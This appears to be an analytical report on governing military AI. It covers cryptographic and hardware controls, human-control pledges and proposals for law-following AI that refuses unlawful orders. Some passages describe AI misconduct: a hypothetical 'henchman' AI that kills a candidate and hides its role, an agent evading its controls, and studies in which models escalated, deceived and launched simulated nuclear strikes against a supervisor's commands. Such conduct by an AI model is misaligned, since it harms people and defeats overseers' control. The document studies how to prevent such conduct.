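Nuclear controls work as well as they do partly because a bomb is a physical object. Guards can notice if one is stolen, and the thief has only a single weapon with a lock deep inside. If someone copies an AI model's weights, the army still has the original and may not notice the theft. The thief can keep guessing codes on new copies, which makes a limit on wrong codes useless, and can delete any lock that consists only of software. Copying also makes AI harder to count than the missiles that treaty inspectors have checked. An armed drone is a physical object like a bomb, so a lock on its firing circuit could frustrate a thief in much the same way.

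A bomb also has only one dangerous function, so designers know what to block. A language model might both translate radio messages and propose targets. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams notes that AI works across many nuclear systems "rather than operating as a discrete piece of hardware". It can support intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, and so affect how leaders interpret a warning, even if it has no connection to a launch switch. A lock on the whole model would have to stay open nearly all the time. Locking only a few actions, such as releasing a weapon, is more practical, but it would not control the model's advice.

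Nuclear weapons can stay locked because nobody has used one in war since 1945, whereas military AI is in use every day. At the pace officials reported for Maven in the war with Iran, about 340 targets a day, a distant code-holder would have had to approve a strike about every four minutes, day and night. Armies would probably release the code for a whole campaign instead. Control would then pass to the unit, as in Wiesner's example of the officer who holds the number for the weapon he guards.

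A warhead stays in service for decades, so engineers have time to measure how its parts fail. But a supplier may replace an AI model within months, and the new version can behave differently in situations where the old one passed its tests. Williams warns that safety reviewers can no longer assume that systems will behave largely as designed or that testing will be adequate. Nobody has a figure for a targeting model comparable to a strong link's 1 in 1,000. Even if one existed, multiplying it across several systems would only be valid if they failed independently. If two drones run identical software and receive the same misleading image, the second will probably fail whenever the first does, so P(*B* given *A*) is close to 1 and the second drone is no check on the first.

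Finally, a bomb does nothing until someone fires it, so the designers of nuclear safety devices look for threats from outside, such as a fire or a thief. An AI agent chooses actions as part of its normal work, so it can do damage without any signal to fire. If its training has gone wrong, it may also look for a way around the controls meant to stop it, which a bomb cannot do.

### What does carry over

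The most useful principle is to separate the weapon from the permission to use it. In a drone unit, this means giving the firing code to someone the general does not command. This would not stop a president or defence minister who commanded both the general and the code-holder. The Minuteman case shows that someone also has to check how the code is used in practice, because looking at a panel with eight switches does not reveal whether the crew already knows the number.

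Environmental sensing carries over too. Engineers could design a drone so that its weapon stays unarmed outside a set area, regardless of its targeting model's output. Like a strong link, this control works best if it shares no software or sensors with the model. Weak links need more care. A disabled bomb is usually safe, but a drone that loses power over a town is not, and an air-defence system that shuts down during an attack could cause deaths. Designers therefore have to work out what a safe failure would be for each military AI system.

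Wiesner also recommended building electronic locks into all future weapons, so that the locks would always be available if wanted. Older bombs had only stopgaps, including a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. This is a reason to decide on the controls for an AI system before it enters service.

Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that cover AI. These are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear and related systems might allow accidental or unauthorised use. She observes that the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand the models, so a useful review would need both groups. Such a review could find a code that every crew knows, or a model whose latest update nobody has tested. But unlike a lock, a review only works if the government acts on its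 findings.

### The rule that humans decide on nuclear use

Existing locks keep people from using nuclear weapons without the president's authority. As armed forces adopt AI, governments have also had to consider whether software might take over part of the decision. On November 16, 2024, in Lima, President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

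Congress adopted its own version in section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA. Under this policy, AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision on nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

These commitments apply to different stages of a nuclear launch, which involves informing the president, deciding, and carrying out the decision. The Lima statement covers only the decision, and Section 1638 concerns its execution. Neither would clearly rule out an AI system that alerted the president to an attack under way with no human analyst involved. In a 2022 policy review, the US went further and promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president as well as to executing his decision. The Trump administration repeated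 that promise in May 2026, so the policy has survived a change of government.

China, Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have made similar statements, but the nuclear powers have been unwilling to accept a common rule. On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It called for "human control and oversight" of those systems, including any that use AI, according to the United Nations. Every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, published by the Singapore institute RSIS. The United States had already voted against it in committee (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). American diplomats also opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, arguing that it could lead to centralised global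 control of the technology.

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons, but vaguer, since Bessent did not define a "major" operation or say what the human would have to do. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

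Governments share no definitions of "human control", "in the loop" or "on the loop", according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025). The US Department of Defense counts a human as "in the loop" if a system needs a person to select and authorise specific targets, and "on the loop" if the person can only step in to stop it. A president with eight minutes to decide, who sees only a warning and a list of options that software has produced, would be in the loop by most definitions, but it is much less clear that he would be in control.

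Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), calls the rule necessary but insufficient for this reason. He points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. Kimball proposes a binding agreement on human control, technical talks about automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation, and an end to plans for prompt retaliation. Ending these plans would help even without an agreed definition, because leaders would have more time to question the software's output.

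It is uncertain how soon this will matter. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Department of Defense is using AI to help protect nuclear command systems from hackers, but that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work. They welcome the Lima statement as a first step.

Even if every state kept a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, the promise would not restrain the person in control. In the United States that person is the president, and the promise gives nobody else the power to say no. Section 1638 may help a little, because it requires human action to carry out the president's decision, which keeps some officers in a position to question an unlawful order.

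## Can locks and hardware limit who commands a military AI?

A nuclear lock lets one group hold a weapon while another controls permission to use it. Engineers can use cryptography to divide control of a military AI system in the same way. They can restrict who gives orders, where and for how long a weapon works, and how much force one person can direct. How well these limits work depends on who can change them.

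### Signed orders

A commander can sign each order to a drone with a private key, a secret number stored on the commander's device. The drone carries a matching public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to produce them. It ignores any order without a valid signature, so an enemy who takes over the radio link cannot command it. Each order also needs a serial number and an expiry time, so that the enemy cannot record a genuine order and replay it later.

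Signatures do not help if the enemy captures the commander's device while it is unlocked, or if the unlawful order comes from the commander. An enemy who cannot forge orders can still jam them, including an order to stop. The drone checks signatures against the public key in its memory, so a technician who can replace that key can decide whose orders the drone accepts.

### Three keyholders out of five

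The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is a simple form of multi-party authorisation. A more flexible form gives keys to *n* people and lets the weapon fire once any *k* of them have signed.

Suppose that five people hold keys and three must sign. Each has a 0.1 chance of being compromised, meaning that someone has bribed, threatened or deceived them or stolen their key. If these events are independent, the chance that at least three are compromised is

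10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five keyholders are compromised. There are 10 ways to choose three people out of five, and 5 ways to choose four.

A lawful order has to get through as well. If each keyholder is reachable with probability 0.9 and willing to sign, the chance of getting at least three signatures is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991.

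The same method gives the figures for other rules:

| Signatures needed | Chance that compromised keyholders can approve an order | Chance that a lawful order gets enough signatures |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Two of two | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| One of five | 0.41 | 0.99999 |
| Three of five | 0.0086 | 0.991 |
| Five of five | 0.00001 | 0.59 |

The three-of-five rule does better than a single keyholder on both safety and reliability, because it has two people to spare.

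War lowers the reliability figure. If jamming cuts each keyholder's chance of being reachable to 0.5, a lawful order gets through only half the time, and at 0.3 it gets through about one time in six. Jamming may also cut off all five keyholders at once, making the spares useless. Even when everyone is reachable, collecting signatures takes time that a unit under missile attack may not have. An army could exempt defensive fire from the rule, but then a commander could get around it by calling an attack defensive.

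The safety figure depends on the keyholders' independence. If a general can dismiss all five and appoint replacements, the keyholders can't stop an unlawful strike that the general wants. If the general is compromised with probability 0.1, the chance of misuse is then at least 0.1, about twelve times the figure for five independent keyholders.

A general who controls two of the five keyholders needs only one more signature. If each of the other three has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.9³. Controlling two keyholders therefore raises the risk from under 1% to about 27%, even though the drones still require three signatures. For this reason, the keyholders should answer to different superiors. A delay of some weeks before the drones accept a new keyholder would also help, because nobody could then replace all five overnight, but an army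 that had lost three keyholders in a bombardment would have to wait before it could fire.

### Limits on place and numbers

The research organisation Forethought is looking for rules that would make it harder to use autonomous weapons against a government's domestic opponents. Its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists multi-party authorisation, geofencing and a limit on how much autonomous force any one person can command.

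A geofence is a boundary outside which a weapon will not fire. If the capital is outside the boundary, a general cannot use geofenced drones against demonstrators in front of the parliament. The fence would also limit the damage from a faulty targeting model. But a drone usually finds its position from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or fake. A drone that has lost its position can hold its fire, which lets the enemy disarm it by jamming, or it can fire anyway, which makes the fence useless. Front lines also move, so someone needs the power to redraw the boundary during a war, and that person can extend it to include the capital.

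Trusted servers can also verify roughly where a chip is without satellites. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method could show that a chip has not left the country, but it is much too coarse to keep a drone away from a particular square.

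Software could cap the force each person commands, so that a large operation would need many people. If a unit has 300 drones and each person can direct at most 20, using all of them takes 15 commanders, any of whom might refuse or warn someone. The cap also limits what a thief can do with one stolen login. The right cap is hard to define because 20 small scouts are not equivalent to 20 bombers, and it offers little protection if the 15 commanders share their passwords or all obey the same general.

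If the enemy killed a commander in battle, the cap would leave 20 drones idle until somebody took them over. Forethought accepts that some of its proposed rules may slow AI adoption, and prefers those that reduce capability only a little. A tight cap would reduce it a lot, since much of the appeal of autonomous weapons is that one person can direct so many.

### Permissions that expire

An army might want to switch off a drone that the enemy has captured, but a stop signal is unreliable because the enemy can block it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires. The device stops working unless it receives a new signed code at regular intervals.

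The idea of building locks into weapons is older than today's military AI. In 2014 the armed group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with enough US-supplied equipment for three army divisions. In the Scientific American essay *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain argued that existing technology might have made it possible to disarm ISIS from a distance. In a summary on Slashdot, he suggested that tanks could require a code every six months or so from the country that owned them.

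The right interval between renewals is hard to choose. If permission lasts six months, a tank captured at a random moment will keep working for another three months on average. ISIS used its captured equipment to take the Mosul Dam that same summer, so many of the weapons might still have worked under a six-month limit. A daily code would have stopped them much sooner, but an army whose communications failed for a day would lose the use of its own weapons. Zittrain also warned that kill switches could encourage governments to hand out more weapons, which would make things worse if the switches proved easy to circumvent.

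Expiring permissions also give power to whoever renews them. Ukraine faced a similar dependence in October 2026, when an outside company limited the speed at which its drones could use a satellite service. Many of these drones communicate through Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink. According to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026), the terminals stopped working above 100 miles (160 km) per hour. Serhii Beskrestnov, a specialist known as "Flash", said Ukrainian forces had received no warning and that the change had disrupted a number of missions. He believed the motive was political.

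One Ukrainian corps confirmed cancelling some missions (NV, *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h*, 2026). The defence minister later announced that Starlink was back to its normal speed (RFE/RL, *Starlink Speed Restored, Says Ukrainian Defense Minister*), but by November 12 Ukraine was reporting new restrictions (SatNews, *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones*, 2026).

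So a technical limit can restrict an army in the middle of a war if someone outside the army controls the limit. But this one depended on a drone's speed, regardless of whether its mission was lawful.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A tamper-evident log is a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that changes if the data change. If *e*ᵢ is the log's *i*th entry and *H* is the hash function, each new fingerprint also covers the one before it:

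*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

Anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate every later fingerprint. That is easy for whoever controls the computer, so an outsider, such as an inspector, has to keep copies of the fingerprints. A general could still withhold the log, but could not rewrite it without the inspector finding out.

A log can deter people who expect someone to read it, but it cannot block an order. Forethought proposes that logs of the US government's AI use should be federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. Wartime logs have gaps because drones crash with their records on board and jamming interrupts uploads. Someone who wants to hide a strike can blame the enemy for the gap. Even a complete log shows only what a general ordered, not what the general knew about the people in the targeted building.

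### Rules enforced by a chip

The limits described so far mostly run on computers that the military owns and can reprogram. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would move the rules into sealed hardware. Three 2025 papers commissioned by the British research agency ARIA developed the idea from a concept by the researcher David Dalrymple. FlexHEG's main purpose was to let rival states check each other's AI development, but the same hardware could enforce rules on who commands a system.

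The design adds a guarantee processor and a protective enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small secure computer that sits between the chip and the outside world. It can inspect the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip, sign statements about them and, if its makers configure it to, block them. The enclosure surrounds both chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a mesh of conductors in its walls whose electrical resistance changes if someone breaks through. Sensors that detect the change can trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys or burns out the AI chip. A battery keeps the sensors running if an attacker cuts the power.

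Heat is one engineering problem, because an advanced AI chip can give off 1,200 watts and the enclosure has to let that heat escape while keeping tools out. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably break the best existing enclosures, though they cannot estimate the cost per device.

A guarantee processor can either prove that its owner followed a rule or enforce the rule. As proof, it signs a statement, for example that a drone ran only the approved targeting model last week. The owner can still run a different model next week and stop providing proof. If the processor enforces the rule, it will not run any other model. Proof requires only a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows whether someone has opened it, while enforcement requires an enclosure that disables the chip before an intruder can bypass the rule. Petrie and colleagues also describe a compromise, the binding commitment,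 in which an owner accepts a rule for a fixed period and cannot cancel it early.

An enforced rule could stop a commander from launching drones in a coup, whereas proof might expose the commander only afterwards.

Rules have to change as technology changes and people find errors. A guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had signed it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work through a version in which the parties are states:

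1. All the named parties must sign a new set of rules.
2. The rules expire after a fixed time, perhaps three months, so that nobody can keep using an old version.
3. If the parties cannot agree on new rules, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current ones.
4. If the rules expire with no update or extension, the chip locks itself.

The extension stops one party from disabling everybody's chips by refusing to sign. But it also lets a few parties agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for their own chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest numbering the signatures in a way that would prevent conflicting versions, and leave the details to future research.

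In a domestic version, the defence ministry, the legislature and a court might each hold a key, so that no general could loosen the rules alone. But a dispute between the three could disable the army during an invasion, so they would need some way to extend the rules without full agreement. Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever sets the rules can "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the chips.

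Like any security mechanism, the hardware can enforce only rules it can check, such as a requirement for three signatures. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could easily detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was "dropping packages or bombs".

### Why drones are harder than data centres

Aarne and Petrie designed FlexHEG for data centres and call its use in military systems such as drones "quite speculative". They do not know how to turn arms control commitments into rules that a chip can check. They also do not know how to build the chip into a drone so that an army could not easily swap it for an unrestricted one in wartime. Nor is it clear to them how other states could confirm that the army had installed the chip properly without learning too much about the drone.

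Chip swapping is a serious problem because it bypasses the enclosure. An army has workshops, spare parts and the drone's designs, so its technicians could replace the sealed chip with an ordinary one. They could do this even if the sealed chip destroyed itself when removed, because they would no longer need it. Engineers could make the motors or the firing circuit refuse to work with a different chip, but the army could replace those parts too.

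A sealed chip might still hinder a general who wanted to seize power overnight, because refitting 300 drones takes time and many technicians, some of whom might reveal the plan. It would be a much weaker restraint on a government in a long war, because its factories could build drones without the chip.

The general-purpose models that militaries use for planning and intelligence are better candidates because they run on expensive chips in a few buildings, where cameras, seals and inspections can make up for a weak enclosure. Petrie and colleagues describe controlled deployment, in which a model's weights stay encrypted except on approved chips that run it with particular safeguards. This would prevent a thief from using copied weights and a unit with valid access from removing the safeguards.

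In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie give a domestic reason for wanting such hardware. If a country's military is largely based on AI, they write, "whoever controls those AI systems will have *de facto* control of that country". They think strong hardware guarantees could therefore be extremely valuable for keeping the military under democratic, civilian control.

That depends on who holds the keys, and the choice of keyholders matters more as the locks get stronger. Sealed hardware that accepted updates only from a president would protect that president's control of the drones against rebellious officers and foreign hackers, but also against a court or legislature trying to stop an unlawful order.

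### What engineers had built by 2026

Software that requires several signatures is ordinary technology, but sealed hardware that enforces rules on AI chips is still mostly a design. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 kinds of hardware control on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". FlexHEG's verification design got the second-lowest rating, "requires R&D". Hardware that would need several parties' approval before it began training an AI model was rated "speculative". Ansari found no prototype of it and no answer to what should happen if a signatory does not respond, a problem an army would face whenever the enemy jammed its communications.

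Ansari argues that designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, because they cannot expect to make it tamper-proof against a state. This is a sensible goal for inspections, but during a coup nobody may be there to check for tampering.

Some components already exist. Petrie and Aarne mention an early prototype that monitors a chip's power consumption. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, carries secret keys from the factory, checks that its basic software has a valid signature and can report on its own state. These features belong to confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing them. In May, the US standards agency NIST published draft guidance on using confidential computing in cloud services (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026, in *Hardware-Enabled Security*). Ansari cautions that protections that work in a data centre may fail in small devices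 in the field.

Replacing the chips already in use would be slow. Petrie and Aarne wanted their hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027. But they estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to their designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced AI. Even if manufacturers had started when the paper came out in April 2025, the change would have taken until about the end of 2028 at the earliest. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also predicts that older chips will keep running for years with few or no guarantees. The problem is worse for drones, because a small recognition model does not need the newest chips.

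The US military is paying for some related hardware. The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025) lists GUARD, a $4.8 million project led by the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. It combines an Nvidia chip with security hardware that checks for a safe environment before the chip processes critical information. The project aims to reach level 5 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness, well short of a finished product. A $600,000 Army project is improving a printable ink that can physically destroy electronics to prevent tampering.

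Both projects could protect equipment if an enemy captures it. Neither project's description mentions a keyholder outside the department, so the hardware would give the department more control over its AI without limiting what its commanders can order.

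## Can a military AI be made to refuse unlawful orders, and can that be tested?

A lock on a drone can check a signature or a position on a map, but it cannot read an emergency decree, as a language model can. Some lawyers and computer scientists therefore want AI systems that judge whether an order is lawful and refuse it if it isn't. Such systems could stop an unlawful order even when every signature on it is valid.

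### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. A law-following AI refuses illegal orders, and it also refuses to use illegal means to carry out a legal order. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its boss whenever it expects to get away with it. A henchman might still obey most laws, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid the police.

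Their military example is set in 2032. A president who is trailing in an election secretly orders a team of AI agents to kill the rival candidate. When the agents discover that the candidate will cross a bridge in a self-driving bus, they hack the bus and steer it over the edge, imitating the coding style of foreign hackers to conceal their involvement. Human soldiers would have a duty to disobey such an order, but an AI henchman would carry it out if the president seemed likely to escape the consequences.

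Human officials also hesitate because they fear prison or a lawsuit. These threats don't deter an AI agent, and legal immunity often protects the government that uses it. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want developers to build agents that refuse unlawful orders, and governments to test for this before using the agents in sensitive roles. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) traces the idea to agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. Agency law assumes that such people must obey the law, whatever their employer wants.

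Older proposals for lawful machines mostly relied on programmers to translate each legal rule into code. Language models can read the law directly, and they have become much better at it. GPT-3.5's best grade in law school exams in 2022 was a B, while OpenAI's o3 received several A+ grades in 2025, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). Three of the four people who proposed law-following AI helped organise the workshop, but many of the discussions among the more than forty scholars who attended were about the proposal's weaknesses. One obvious weakness is that a model can know the law and still break it.

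O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (which deals with wrongs such as injuring someone), and do not demand obedience to every law. A military system would also need to follow the laws of war. Many states accepted in a 2023 political declaration that their military use of AI must comply with those laws.

A system could judge whether an order is lawful in two main ways. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might act on a conclusion that hardly any lawyer shares. Or it could predict how a court would rule, which ties its decisions to a human authority. The prediction would have to ignore some things that affect real verdicts. An assassination does not become legal because the president would pardon everyone involved, or because the system could hide the evidence. Prediction also works poorly for the many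 rules on the executive branch that courts are unlikely ever to consider.

The system's main response to an illegal order is to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues think it should probably consult a human lawyer in some situations, but they warn that asking about every legal question would make it much less efficient. Designers would also have to decide whether the system should report the order. If it only refuses, a general can reword the order until the system complies, or try another system. An outside inspector could notice these repeated attempts by reading a tamper-evident log of every refusal.

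### A narrower rule against coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from Forethought, are concerned with one kind of unlawful order, an order to help overthrow the constitutional government. They suggest several rules, though they are unsure which would work best:

- AI that pilots weapons should obey the law and refuse orders to break it.
- More speculatively, fully autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens. They could fight abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems. If citizens rebelled, only human soldiers could respond.
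- AI that helps to develop other AI should refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty.
- AI in a government institution should, if possible, follow only orders that fit the institution's official purpose. A defence ministry's model would not work on the president's re-election campaign, for example.

Obeying the ban on firing at citizens requires much less legal judgement than obeying the law in general. A drone would have to determine which country it was in and whether the people in front of it were foreign invaders, but not whether an emergency decree was valid. A general might still lie to it about these facts.

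Even with the ban, drones could help a coup without firing, for instance by following members of parliament or blocking the roads to the capital. The ban would also stop a lawful government from using autonomous weapons against armed rebels. That could decide the conflict if the rebels had taken over drones and removed the rule from them, although the government could still use its weapons against those drones.

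### An order under a disputed decree

Suppose a president has declared an emergency and banned gatherings in the capital. The legislature has voted to end the emergency, but the president says too few members were present for the vote to count. A court will hear the case tomorrow. Tonight thousands of people are protesting outside the parliament, and a general, citing the decree, orders a drone unit to film them, drop tear gas and shoot anyone who tries to enter the building.

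Let *p* be the model's estimate of the chance that an order is unlawful. Let *H* be the harm from obeying the order if it is unlawful, and *D* the harm from refusing it if it is lawful. Obeying has an expected harm of *pH*, and refusing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*D*. Refusing is therefore better when

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

With some invented figures for harm, the rule gives these thresholds:

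| Order | *H* | *D* | Refuse if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film the crowd | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Drop tear gas on the crowd | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Shoot demonstrators | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Shoot gunmen who are storming the parliament | 100 | 100 | 50% |

If the model estimates a 40% chance that the court will reject the decree, it will film the crowd but won't use gas or shoot demonstrators. It has especially strong reason not to shoot, because shooting unarmed people may be unlawful even under a valid decree. It can also refer the question to a lawyer outside the general's command. Waiting until morning would do little harm if the crowd is peaceful.

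A general can get around a model's refusal to attack demonstrators by telling it that they are gunmen. A drone's cameras might show otherwise, but a planning model in an office depends on what the army tells it. In war, a general who knows that families are sheltering in a former enemy headquarters can keep this out of the system, and the model then has no reason to refuse the strike.

Someone also has to decide how the model should interpret an unclear law. Davidson and colleagues consider three methods and find a danger in each. If the model follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, the writer gains great power, because nobody else may know those intentions. If it predicts the judgement of a committee or court and always defers to it, that body could stage a coup itself, whereas a human army would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed to run the country. If the model relies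 on its own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole.

They therefore recommend testing an enormous number of edge cases before deployment, including absurd ones, to find principles that fail catastrophically as rarely as possible. In the protest scenario, testers might forge the decree, close the court or put a few armed people in the crowd.

### What refusals would cost an army

Critics worry that refusals would weaken command. A weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target can endanger allied troops who rely on it, as Lawfare points out. An enemy might also learn to provoke refusals, for example by making its vehicles look like ambulances. And an enemy that expects refusals has less reason to fear the weapons, which is the same always/never problem that nuclear weapons pose.

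How serious this is depends on how often a model wrongly refuses. O'Keefe and colleagues cite test results from early 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It refused 85% to 99% of the requests it should have refused, but complied with only 71% to 85% of those it should have accepted. Those were requests to a chatbot, and a newer model trained for military work might do much better.

Even so, the figures show that wrong refusals can far outnumber right ones when most orders are lawful. Suppose that 1 order in 100 is unlawful, and that a model refuses 95% of unlawful orders and 20% of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it rightly refuses 95 and wrongly refuses 1,980, so only about one refusal in 22 is right. Officers would soon demand an override, and a general could use it to force through an unlawful order. If the model wrongly refused only 1 lawful order in 1,000, it would make about 10 wrong refusals,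 and about nine in ten of its refusals would be right.

Supporters can reply that armies already expect soldiers to disobey clearly criminal orders and can still fight. A model that refused only clear crimes would rarely interfere with lawful combat. O'Keefe and colleagues also compare their proposal with banning AI agents from government. A ban would give up the technology's benefits, and foreign rivals might not adopt one. They admit that requiring proof of lawfulness before deployment could slow adoption too, and leave that problem to future work.

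The case for refusal is therefore strongest for orders to use force at home, where a coup is the main danger and a delay usually does less harm. It is weaker for air defence, where a wrong refusal can kill people within minutes.

### Whose reading of the law counts

Much of the law of war does not give clear answers. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Lawfare quotes the view that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. States also struggle to define how directly civilians must take part in the fighting to become lawful targets. Even a model that is excellent at legal reasoning could therefore face questions that have no agreed answer.

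The law of war also mostly regulates how armies use weapons, and only occasionally how manufacturers design them. One exception is the ban on poisoned weapons. Requiring weapons to be built to refuse unlawful orders would therefore be unusual but not unprecedented. Workshop participants thought it might make sense where rules on use alone could not ensure an army's lawful conduct, for instance because its AI agents act with little supervision.

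Other laws fit AI badly because they were written for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to software. O'Keefe and colleagues think courts could work around this, and for now they ask whether a person who took the same action would probably be breaking the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* adds that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Sullivan's warning about machines that find many more lawful targets is similar, because a law-following AI would have no reason to refuse any of those strikes.

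In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether requiring AI to follow the law would intrude on that power. In the protest case, if the model has to accept the opinion of the president's lawyers that the decree is valid, the president can end its refusal with a memo. If it doesn't have to, software can overrule the elected head of government, perhaps wrongly.

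Giving courts the final word creates another risk, because a single judge might be able to change the behaviour of every government AI at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that three judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such cases first.

Proponents of law-following AI argue that the law is a better guide than moral values chosen by an AI company, because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about it. This argument is good in a working democracy but much weaker where a ruler controls both the legislature and the courts, since a law-following AI would then help enforce the ruler's laws.

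### Retraining the model

A ruler who dislikes a model's refusals can have it retrained or order a new one without them. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards on the way to seizing power. But they argue that one person can't remove certain safeguards, such as usage terms that a supplier enforces technically. They also think leaders who see no clear opportunity for a coup may never seriously consider one.

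Training a military AI to refuse unlawful orders is a better check on a general than on a president. Removing the refusal means retraining the system, which takes time and skilled people, any of whom might warn others. A general who decides on a coup at short notice has to use the drones as they are, whereas a president has years to appoint a compliant minister, who can require obedient systems in the next contract.

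O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making retraining harder with AI chips that would run only certified law-following agents. Congress could require the government to use these chips. Their protection would depend on who controls certification, just as the protection from sealed hardware depends on who holds the keys.

### Models in simulated wars

A refusal also has to work in practice, and experiments with simulated wars give reasons for caution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), by Fujimoto and Benz of a US national laboratory, summarises two of these experiments. In the earlier one, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, five language models played the leaders of rival countries in scenarios that included invasions and cyberattacks. They could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Another model described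 the consequences of their choices.

All the tested models showed a statistically significant initial escalation, and some of the jumps were sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. Violent or nuclear actions were rare, but most of the models took them at least occasionally. In war, a rare action can matter more than the average, which would look moderate even for a model that launched one nuclear strike in 1,000 otherwise peaceful actions.

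Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with twelve newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and versions of Claude, Llama and Qwen. Some models deceived others or took catastrophic actions without being told to. Some even launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Models with stronger reasoning were not reliably safer.

Those strikes complicate the case for refusal. A law-following AI must sometimes disobey its commander, but these models disobeyed by using force when they had orders not to. Developers can try to train a model so that it may refuse to use force but never starts using it without an order. A lock on the weapon could stop the model from using force without an order even if the training failed.

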